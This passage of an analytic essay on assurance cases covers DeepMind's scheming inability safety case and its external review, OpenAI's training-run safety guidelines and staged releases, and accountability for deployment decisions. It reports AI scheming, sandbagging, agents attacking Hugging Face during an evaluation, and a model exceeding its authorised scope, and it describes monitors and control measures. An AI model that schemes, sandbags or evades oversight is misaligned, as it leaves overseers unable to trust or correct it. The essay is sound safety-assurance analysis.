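| Evidence | A record or observation | Last night's test results |
| Argument | The reasoning from the evidence to the claim | The tests cover each kind of refund, so refunds will be right |
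| Assumption | Something the argument relies on without proving it | The bank reads yen amounts in hundredths |
| Defeater | A specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence | The bank may read yen in whole units |

The payment company's head of operations could support the claim about 500,000 yen with three smaller claims:

1. The installed program is the one that CI tested. The evidence is a matching hash.
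2. Each refund pays the customer what the shop approved. The evidence is that every regression test passes, including the yen test.
3. If refunds go wrong anyway, the loss stays small. The program refuses any refund above 50,000 yen, the shop makes at most ten refunds a day, and an accountant checks the bank's records each evening and can switch the service off. Ten refunds of 50,000 yen come to 500,000 yen.

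The test results appear only under the second claim. The third seems to offer protection even if the tests have missed something.

A colleague then adds the defeater about whole units. It removes the support for the second claim and weakens the third, because the program's limit also counts in hundredths. A refund of 50,000 yen passes the limit as 5,000,000 hundredths, and the bank pays out 5 million yen. Ten of these refunds would cost the company almost 50 million yen before the accountant saw the first one. The test and the limit both relied on the same false assumption about the bank, so they were not the separate protections they appeared to be.

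Rerunning the tests cannot remove this defeater, because they never contact the bank. One refund through the bank's trial system would settle the question. The company could also ask the bank to enforce the limit, which would protect the company even if the program were wrong.

Some doubts will remain. For example, if the accountant is ill one evening, two days of errors could cost a million yen. An honest assurance case includes that figure so that someone can decide whether to accept the risk or arrange a substitute.

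### DeepMind's argument about scheming

An AI model is scheming if it covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Toward Safety Cases for AI Scheming* (2024) announced an early sketch of how a developer might argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, and described the sketch as lacking details crucial to a strong case.

It is hard to prove that a model has no hidden goals. It may be easier to show that the model is not capable enough to do much harm if it has them. AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, said that the models of 2024 lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that capability evaluations were therefore enough.

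Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in May 2025. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, summarise it before criticising it. In outline:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
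2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or the other.
3. It therefore cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

Stealth here means the model's ability to get around the people and systems that oversee it. Situational awareness means its ability to use knowledge of itself and its surroundings. The argument is valid, and if its first premise is true, DeepMind needs to rule out only one of the two abilities.

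DeepMind supports the first premise by comparing the model to employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. DeepMind also describes how a model might do harm from inside the company by sabotaging its code, research or decisions. For the second premise, it relies on evaluations in which the model attempts tasks that stand in for the real abilities.

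Barrett and colleagues call DeepMind's evaluations thoughtful and commend the company for publishing them for others to use. They also find the case more explicit about its structure and some of its possible defeaters than most public justifications for deploying such models.

### How the review worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for writing and examining assurance cases. It aims for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Bloomfield co-wrote the review, so the team was testing his method as well as DeepMind's case.

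The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence one another. They then checked its scope and logic, drew up their own model of the system and looked for ways in which it could cause severe harm. Two of them went through the argument element by element, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case does not justify deployment.

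Two reviewers tried to weigh the evidence using confirmation theory, comparing how likely a result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. They valued the discipline of this method but did not find its outputs directly useful. The team decided not to publish numerical scores because the necessary probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

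### What the reviewers found

DeepMind's case did not define severe harm. Another DeepMind paper describes severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues reply that DeepMind must still state what its own case covers, since nobody can check a claim about an undefined harm. For their review, they defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

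They also could not tell which system or deployment the case covered. "Gemini 2.5 Pro" could mean the bare model, or the model with memory, software tools and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could mean use inside Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Gmail and Search. A model that helps a few researchers has far fewer ways to cause a disaster than one that can change software on billions of phones.

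Barrett and colleagues criticise the premise about employees more heavily. They found only a short paragraph supporting it, which they consider an intuitive analogy, and they offer two counterexamples. One is the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. The other is Knight Capital, a trading firm that deployed faulty code in 2012, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to a powerful system and a failure of ordinary controls, not stealth.

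Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The loss from CrowdStrike's update was above it, at an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. That one example refutes the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It is weaker evidence about a model with harmful intentions, which might have to act more than once or explain itself afterwards. But a saboteur who needs only one bad change can hope it will look like an honest mistake, and DeepMind's case gives no reason to think this takes exceptional skill.

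The reviewers found the second premise better supported. They judged that the evaluations give moderate support to the claim that the model does poorly on these particular tests of stealth and situational awareness, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. The case also did not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

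Even a sound case of this kind may not last. Developers want their models to understand their situation, plan creatively and grasp what other people know, because these abilities make a better product. The same abilities can also contribute to scheming. DeepMind said its case should cover immediate successors within four months, but it gave no measurable sign that would show the case had expired.

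Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether the case informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5. The model's published documentation cites it, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. How damaging the review is depends on the case's purpose. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, under which the missing definitions are serious. If DeepMind meant the paper mainly as research into evaluations, the lack of a hazard list or an estimate of remaining risk is less surprising.

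DeepMind had a small part in the review. Mary Phuong, the lead author of its paper, clarified the intended top-level claim before the work began, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. Barrett and colleagues understand that DeepMind made the claim broad deliberately, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They describe their review as a first response and say that a fuller process could involve several exchanges between developer and reviewers. They also consider the gaps typical of the field.

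### Why evaluating the product may not be enough

According to one counter-case, evaluations of a model cannot justify deploying it if it could cause severe harm. An evaluation records what the model did on certain tasks on certain days. Barrett and colleagues point out that the aviation, nuclear power, car and medical device industries always require assurance about the development process and the organisation, in addition to product tests.

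Evidence about process can show what a test score can't, such as who may change the model after the evaluation, whether staff would report a worrying result, and whether anyone would act on the report. In the payment service, a log might show that an engineer can alter the refund limit without a second person's approval. The tests would still pass, but the case would need a new defence against a mistaken or dishonest engineer.

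Another counter-case concerns human oversight, which DeepMind's argument depends on. An AI system can produce more work than people can review, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. Reviewers also get tired of false alarms and come to trust the system. A developer that relies on oversight should therefore describe who checks what and how much of it they have time to read.

There is a strong argument for requiring more than product tests when the harm is severe, because no practical number of tests can establish a very low failure rate. But evidence about process is indirect. TSB's board had statements of readiness from every part of the bank, yet the two data centres still differed. A careful process makes some errors less likely, and it is most useful when those errors are specified in the assurance case.

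### Confirmation bias and paper safety

Someone asked to argue that a system is safe has a motive to stop looking for reasons why it isn't. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports the criticism that asking for such an argument encourages motivated reasoning at the expense of objective risk assessment. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, advises trying to show that the system is unsafe instead, and Barrett and colleagues adopted her advice for their review.

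The Nimrod disaster is the best-known example of a failed safety case. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the fleet's recently completed safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire. The people responsible for the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave proposed calling such documents "risk cases" and keeping them short and easy to understand.

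Bloomfield, who has worked on assurance cases for decades, also worries about paperwork. He writes that safety cases risk becoming, or may already be, detached from the understanding they are supposed to support. AI could make this worse, since it can write a long, consistent case that nobody involved understands. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand a complicated system until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

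Bloomfield proposes that a case include an "Understanding Basis", which explains why the people involved understand enough to make the decision. Each participant would also write a statement of their own understanding that others could challenge. At the payment company, the head of operations might have to explain how the refund limit works without reading from the case. The idea is sensible, but he presents it as work in progress, and the statements could become another form to fill in, which AI can also write.

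Another objection applies even to diligent authors. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, argues that any list of worrying scenarios for such systems will be incomplete because some outcomes will be impossible to anticipate. This is another instance of the environment gap, which an assurance case cannot close, although a good one will state which dangers its authors considered.

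The evidence that assurance cases make systems safer is also thin. A fair test would compare accidents in similar systems with and without a case. This is difficult because serious accidents are rare, and because industries that require safety cases usually also require inspections, training and incident reports. If such an industry has few accidents, it is hard to tell how much the cases contributed.

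### What defenders reply

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in the same discussion of motivated reasoning, expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. He says working on them improved his understanding of how to reduce AI risks. For example, he noticed that a fault can be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. The payment example supports him on a small scale, because writing down the case revealed that the refund limit relied on the same assumption as the test.

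Defenders can also answer the charge of bias by changing the procedure. Assurance 2.0 makes searching for defeaters part of building the case, so a case with no recorded doubts looks unfinished. An independent team can then look for doubts that the case's writers overlooked or preferred to avoid. The DeepMind review shows that even a part-time team can do this when some of its members have never worked on a safety case.

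Reviewers who set out to show that a system is unsafe will probably find something wrong with any case, so the review by Barrett and colleagues doesn't show how well such reviewers can tell a sound case from a poor one. METR faced a similar problem with its maintainers, and measured how often they rejected human-written changes that the projects had already merged. Barrett and colleagues reviewed a single case and had no accepted one to compare it with. Some of their objections are about form. For example, they list DeepMind's either-or argument as a breach of the notation's rules, although its logic is valid.

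Four person-months is also a long time for one round of review at a company that releases a new model every few weeks. But the team had many of its main doubts, including that the case was incomplete, when it first read the case. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit of a review from a few experienced readers in the first week, if it were willing to wait for their answer.

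### Releasing in stages instead

Many software companies prefer to make small changes, releasing each one to a few users, watching what happens and returning to the old version if something goes wrong. On this view, people learn more from a few days of real use than from a long argument about what might happen.

Real use supplies evidence that no simulated bank can. If the payment company had sent its first yen refund and then waited for the bank statement, it would have lost 495,000 yen and learned of the error that day. It would have found the same error by using the trial system, without losing any money, but not every outside service has one.

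A small rollout stage limits the harm, but it also produces evidence slowly. If the company sends 1% of its roughly 670 daily refunds through a new version, that version handles about seven a day. A fault that affects one refund in 100 would take about 15 days to appear on average, and the company would need about 45 days without an error to rule out that failure rate at 95% confidence. If it releases the version to everyone after two days without an error, it has therefore checked mainly for faults that affect a large share of refunds.

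Staged release and rollback work well if the harm is small each time, shows up quickly and can be undone. They also require that the early users resemble the later ones and that the old version still works.

| Possible harm | Can staging and rollback replace most prior argument? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A broken button on the refund page | Yes | Users notice at once, and the old page returns in minutes |
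| Refunds of the wrong amount | Partly | Someone must compare bank records, and the company may not recover the money |
| Stolen card numbers | No | Rollback stops further theft but cannot recover the numbers |
| Backups that nobody can restore | No | The fault may stay hidden until the company needs one |
| An AI agent that behaves well only while few people use it | No | The early stages would give false reassurance |

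A company can therefore use an assurance case and a staged release together. The case can include the claim that the company can detect and reverse a fault, and the defeaters of that claim are often easy to test. For example, the company can practise a rollback before release and plant a wrong refund to see whether the accountant finds it.

AI companies use staged release too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited number of the company's staff a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the evaluations before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. The staged release let the company find the failures before the public had the model.

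The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that a company that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". This is plausible because each patch removes a failure that somebody noticed, so more and more of the remaining failures are hard to notice. As the models become more capable, a later failure may also do irreversible damage. OpenAI's experience is good evidence that limited use finds faults, but it provides little evidence about the faults that limited use misses.

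### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Staged release also assumes that nothing serious can happen before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, on hold. Before going ahead, OpenAI used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards, which amounts to a staged release inside the laboratory.

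On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed as a general rule that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such run with a frontier model. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

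The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical guidelines. Developers should:

- clean up training tasks so that they do not reward cheating;
- track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further work;
- attack their own isolated test environments to find ways out;
- store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter;
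- watch for harmful actions as they happen, with alerts that can pause a run automatically.

The proposal also covers the decision to proceed. Several senior leaders would review the safety case, and each could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists written dissents among the guidelines. These would be "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. Pre-mortems are a way to search for defeaters, and they could help reduce the confirmation bias that critics of safety cases worry about.

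Most of these items, though, are safeguards and procedures, which are only part of an assurance case. A developer that follows every guideline still has to state how much risk it considers acceptable and argue that these measures together keep the risk below that level. Mowshowitz welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence against the claim that training has given the model acceptable aims.

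The guidelines cover reinforcement learning only, and not the deployment of the finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had also introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI has also built a control that stops a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. That is fast, but someone or something must first notice the problem, and 35 seconds may be too long if a model has already reached an outside system.

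OpenAI has arranged some independent review as well. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first work will complement its safety cases, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' safeguards.
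2. Strong evaluations and deliberate attacks do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are narrower than DeepMind's and easier to challenge one at a time. Apollo will also see training data, unreleased models and monitoring records, none of which the DeepMind reviewers had. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may explain how these restrictions affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

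A later proposal from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would extend the principle to the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek press report of 1 December, every company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards when its models are about to pass a set capability level. The criteria at the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

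## Organisational evidence: who owns the deployment decision

An assurance case gives the reasons for deploying a system, but somebody still has to read them and decide. That person can be hard to identify once an organisation has divided a release into tasks, because people can mistake a list of finished tasks for a decision to deploy.

### Five true reports and no decision

Suppose the payment company releases its yen refunds without the colleague who worried about whole units. Everyone does their job and reports honestly.

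| Who | What they truthfully report | What they leave to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | The code is written and its test passes | Whether the test expects the right amount |
| Reviewer | The change matches the request and CI is green | How the bank reads yen |
| Release manager | The archive matches the approved code | Whether the code should go out |
| Operations staff | Version 4.2 is installed and running | Whether its refunds are correct |
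| Head of operations | Every item on the release checklist is complete | Whether the checklist covers yen |

The company puts a faulty program into production on the basis of these reports, although nobody has judged whether the company should now send yen to real customers. The head of operations comes closest to making that judgement, but she can learn from the checklist only that the others have finished.

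An orchestrator, the software that coordinates coding agents, adds another true report, that a session is complete. In an example from Romanchuk and Bondar, it reports this if the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no task is still open and the agent has confirmed the declaration at least twice. All of these conditions can be met without anyone running a test or even compiling the code. The signal is useful for deciding when to start the next task, but it is misleading when people later in the process treat it as verification.

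*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake at MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design tool. A deployment service once accepted a request before the running program had changed. The company now checks which version is running and whether it is healthy before counting a deployment as finished.

After a failure, an investigator can trace such reports back without finding anyone who owned the deployment decision. The reviewer cites the CI result, which may rest on what the agent reported, and the only basis for that report may be a phrase in the agent's output.

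### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Thompson (1980) used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one official morally responsible for a government's decisions when so many officials contribute to them in so many ways. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly, and he examines the excuses relevant to each question.

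At the payment company, the release manager might say that a colleague would have shipped the program anyway. The reviewer might say that he didn't know how the bank interprets amounts in yen. The reviewer's excuse is fairly good if he had no way to find out, but poor if he could have called the bank.

Such judgements come after the harm. Thompson's later work, *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), considers how to assign responsibility in advance, with named overseers who answer for the structure. Someone at the payment company would then answer for a checklist that did not include asking the bank. British regulators did something similar after the event when they fined both TSB and its chief information officer.

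### Authority without capacity

Many hands can hide an owner even when everyone has plenty of time. The failure that Romanchuk and Bondar described in January 2026 needs only one reviewer with too much to review. They use two terms:

- **Authority** over a decision is the formal right to make it, recognised by the organisation, whether or not the holder understands it.
- **Capacity** is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision involves and how it could plausibly fail, well enough to justify taking responsibility for it.

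Capacity depends on time, attention and access to things like the code and records of its behaviour, so an expert can lack it on a busy day. For a decision *D* and any person or body *E*, there is a responsibility vacuum when

occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E*: ¬(authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ capacity(*E*, *D*)).

An ownership vacuum exists when a deployment decision is made and no one person has both authority over it and the capacity to understand it, even if different people in the company have each. The developer who supervised the agent may understand the yen change but have no right to release it, while the head of operations has the right to release it but doesn't understand it.

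The formula doesn't fully specify what counts as *E*. If the refunds team holds the authority collectively and one member understands the change, the team seems to satisfy both conditions. A company could therefore remove a vacuum on paper by redrawing its organisation chart. I would count the team as satisfying both conditions only if the member who understands the change can actually stop the release.

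Capacity also concerns what someone could have understood. A reviewer who has an hour for a change and doesn't open it is negligent, but this isn't a responsibility vacuum, because the reviewer had time to understand the change. A vacuum can exist even when everyone follows the procedure correctly.

The term "responsibility vacuum" comes from healthcare. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists and other experts about the monitoring of AI tools after installation. Often, nobody had taken responsibility for this monitoring. One interviewee recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense.

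Nearly all the interviewees knew that such tools get worse as patients, equipment and medical practice change. Owens and colleagues suggest that some institutions have a reason not to check for this decline, since courts do not always hold them liable for harm they say they never knew about. Hiring more staff would not remove that reason. The interviews can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers found people through contacts and recommendations. They do show that a system can be left with no owner after release, even if the release itself was sound.

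### Forty changes in one day

Romanchuk and Bondar write *G* for the rate at which decisions arrive for approval and *H* for the rate at which a person can properly understand them. Suppose coding agents at the payment company produce 40 changes in an eight-hour day and one reviewer must approve each one. She has 12 minutes per change. If she needs an hour to understand a change, *H* is 8 changes a day and *G* is 40, five times as large.

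The reviewer could study eight changes and approve the other 32 because they passed their automated tests, or she could spend 12 minutes on each of the 40 and fully understand none. If she approved only the changes she understood, 160 would be waiting after a five-day week, and reviewing them would take her another 20 working days. Five reviewers could keep up, but the company would need ten if it doubled the number of agents.

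When *G* is far above *H*, Romanchuk and Bondar expect "ritual review", in which reviewers still sign whether or not they understand what they are approving. The records don't show this shift, because an approval after an hour's reading looks the same as one after a glance at CI.

Their argument depends on five conditions:

1. Agents can produce changes faster than any fixed number of people can verify them.
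2. Every approval needs a recorded human action.
3. Nobody owns a batch of changes as a whole.
4. The organisation puts speed ahead of careful verification.
5. Authority attaches to individual changes and not to a batch or system.

### The effect of adding more checks

Companies often add CI checks after a bad release. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that this widens the gap between approval and understanding when reviewers are already short of time. Reading a green mark takes much less time than reading a code change, so each new mark gives a busy reviewer another reason not to open the code. Reviewers who seldom open it gradually lose the habit and the knowledge needed to understand it, so *H* falls. If *H* dropped from 8 to 6, the payment company's reviewer would face almost seven times as many changes as she could understand.

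This is plausible, but the opposite can also happen. If a new check rejects ten of the 40 changes before she sees them, she has 16 minutes for each of the others instead of 12. Another check might save her from looking for formatting mistakes. Checks can also establish some facts better than any reader could, as a matching rebuild does for the origin of a binary.

Whether checks help or harm therefore depends on what reviewers do with the time. Romanchuk and Bondar assume that reviewers spend it approving more changes. This follows from the condition about speed, but they did not measure it. A company could test this by recording how often reviewers open the code before and after it adds a check.

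### What the argument assumes

Romanchuk and Bondar say that review stops working once *G* exceeds *τH*, where the threshold *τ* depends on the difficulty of the changes and the reviewers' expertise and tools. If *H* = 8, review would fail above 16 changes a day with *τ* = 2, but could still handle 40 a day with *τ* = 6. They don't estimate *τ* and argue that their claim only requires such a threshold to exist.

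Some such limit surely exists, since nobody can understand 5,000 changes in a day at under six seconds each. But a company needs to know whether it has passed the limit, and it can't work that out from the argument. Romanchuk and Bondar also describe the failure as a sudden change of regime rather than a gradual loss of quality. But a reviewer with 30 minutes for a one-hour change might well find many of its faults, and Romanchuk and Bondar offer no evidence against this.

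Romanchuk and Bondar use examples of schematic code that correspond to no particular company's system, and they say their conclusion follows from the stated conditions and needs no empirical validation. The paper can help diagnose the problem, but it provides no evidence about how many organisations have it.

The third condition is also a choice. Romanchuk and Bondar list three remedies: slow the agents down, give automated systems the authority to deploy and treat the results as the organisation's liability, or give somebody ownership of a whole batch or system. Under the last of these, the head of operations could own a week's refunds. She would not need to understand 200 changes line by line if she understood the limit that the bank enforces, the evening comparison with the bank's records and how to restore the old version.

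Owning a batch of changes still requires the capacity to assess it. Two changes that are harmless on their own can do damage together, so the owner has to understand how the batch could fail as a whole. If she accepts 200 changes because all 200 passed their automated tests, still no one has judged whether the batch is fit to deploy, even though someone more senior has approved it.

Sorting the changes would help too. Romanchuk and Bondar limit their claim to decisions that are irreversible or expensive to get wrong. If only three of the day's 40 changes can affect money, one reviewer can study all three. But somebody has to sort them correctly, and a change to how the program displays yen might not look like one that can affect money.

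### A company that doubled its output

The best field evidence on *G* and *H* comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a business-software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that he wanted AI to double engineering productivity within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a change that a developer submits for others to review and merge.

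The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from a baseline of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI caused only part of this increase, multiplying the typical adopter's output by about 1.5 on a cautious estimate. The changes also became larger, so developers had not met the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

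The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
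| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. On the same scale, human reviews with comments rose from about 39 to 65, while pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Even so, the merge rate fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. The company's own measure of success therefore reflected the extra output but not the fact that people were examining less of it.

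Neither rate is a good measure of whether the code was fit for use. The merge rate depends on the reviewers, so it can stay high because the changes are good or because the reviewers have become lenient. A change is reversed only if someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. The yen error would not appear in either rate until somebody read a bank statement, and perhaps not even then. He and colleagues add that both rates miss outages and how hard the code is to maintain later.

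The data on bug fixes are harder to interpret because they don't show whether developers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones. At the usage levels of April 2026, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. They were more likely to submit a fix in the week after an AI-written change, but the likelihood of submitting a new feature increased by almost the same amount. He et al. conclude that they see no evidence of a sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out some harm.

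The results fit the start of Romanchuk and Bondar's argument, since the volume of changes outgrew the reviewers and human review became thinner. They don't show that there was a vacuum, because nobody measured what the reviewers understood. An approval without a comment can follow careful reading, and such approvals were common before the target. The condition about human approval also no longer held late in the study, when the company began letting AI review and automatically approve some changes. Whoever set the rules for automatic approval arguably owns those decisions. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to track the code that people no longer read.

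This was one company, with unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so its figures may not apply elsewhere.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends without checking, and to miss problems that it doesn't report. Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish it from the problem they study, which is that above a certain workload reviewers have to rely on automatic signals whether or not they are biased. The two problems need different remedies, because a warning or training might make a biased reviewer look more closely but wouldn't give her more than 12 minutes to do it.

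Accountability seems to reduce automation bias. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. This supports naming the person responsible for each approval, provided that person has time to check.

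Reliance on AI may also reduce what reviewers can check. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found more code and fewer human review comments per line. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." That is one person's account, but a release might depend on experts like him.

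Other evidence suggests that reviewers do examine AI-written code before approving it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes from four of the five agents studied received more comments than human-written changes, although agents' changes were merged faster. However, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source changes made by a person working with AI had no outside review or comment.

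These studies count comments and hours, which are only indirect signs of automation bias. A better test would be to plant known faults in real changes, show a passing CI result to some reviewers and no result to others, and compare how many faults each group finds.

### Rules that name an owner

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires every federal information system to have an authorizing official, a senior person who accepts the risk of operating it (*Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, 2018). Staff prepare a package that includes the security plan, the assessment results and a list of unresolved weaknesses. The official can then authorise the system, authorise it with conditions or refuse. Only the official can make this decision, although they can delegate the preparation.

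The framework expects these officials to be senior enough to understand the risk and to have the authority to accept it. In practice, an official responsible for dozens of systems may still depend on a summary, as TSB's board did.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must complete an assessment before sale and sign a declaration of conformity. By signing, the provider takes responsibility for meeting the Act's requirements. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight of it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also names automation bias and requires the system to be designed to help these people stay aware of it.

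Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify well how much the overseers must understand. The duties also don't begin until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They would probably never apply to the yen refunds, because a program written by AI is not necessarily an AI system.

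AI companies have written their own rules for deployment decisions. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board can reverse leadership's decision. Because the group examines the evidence but others decide, the arrangement works only if the group's reasons reach them intact. OpenAI has since added safety cases and reviews.

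Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 gave the final decision on deployment to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published risk reports and safety roadmaps. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version dropped a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Without such a promise, a named owner can still refuse to deploy, but has to argue for the refusal while competitors carry on.

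### OpenAI's decision against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI used its authority to stop a planned launch. It shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

This compares well with the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI launched despite its testers' unease. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was easier, though, because the tests gave OpenAI a reason to stop, whereas GPT-4o's measurements looked good and the doubts about it were vague. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Astra decision is good evidence that a failed test can block a release at OpenAI, but weaker evidence about what happens when every test passes and somebody is still worried.

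Outsiders can't tell from one refusal how carefully the company approves releases. They would need to know how many releases the same people considered, what evidence they saw each time and how long they had to study it.

### Approval of one exact version

Even a well-informed approval can end up attached to the wrong version of a program. If the head of operations approves version 4.2 on Monday and an agent corrects a small fault on Tuesday, the release page may still show her approval, although she has never seen the new code.

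Pang and colleagues prevent this at MewDesign by treating an approval as a receipt that people can use once. It is valid only if:

- it comes from someone on the list of trusted approvers;
- it names this piece of work, this action and this environment, so approval for a test server doesn't cover production;
- the version it names is exactly the current one;
- nobody has used it before and it has not expired.

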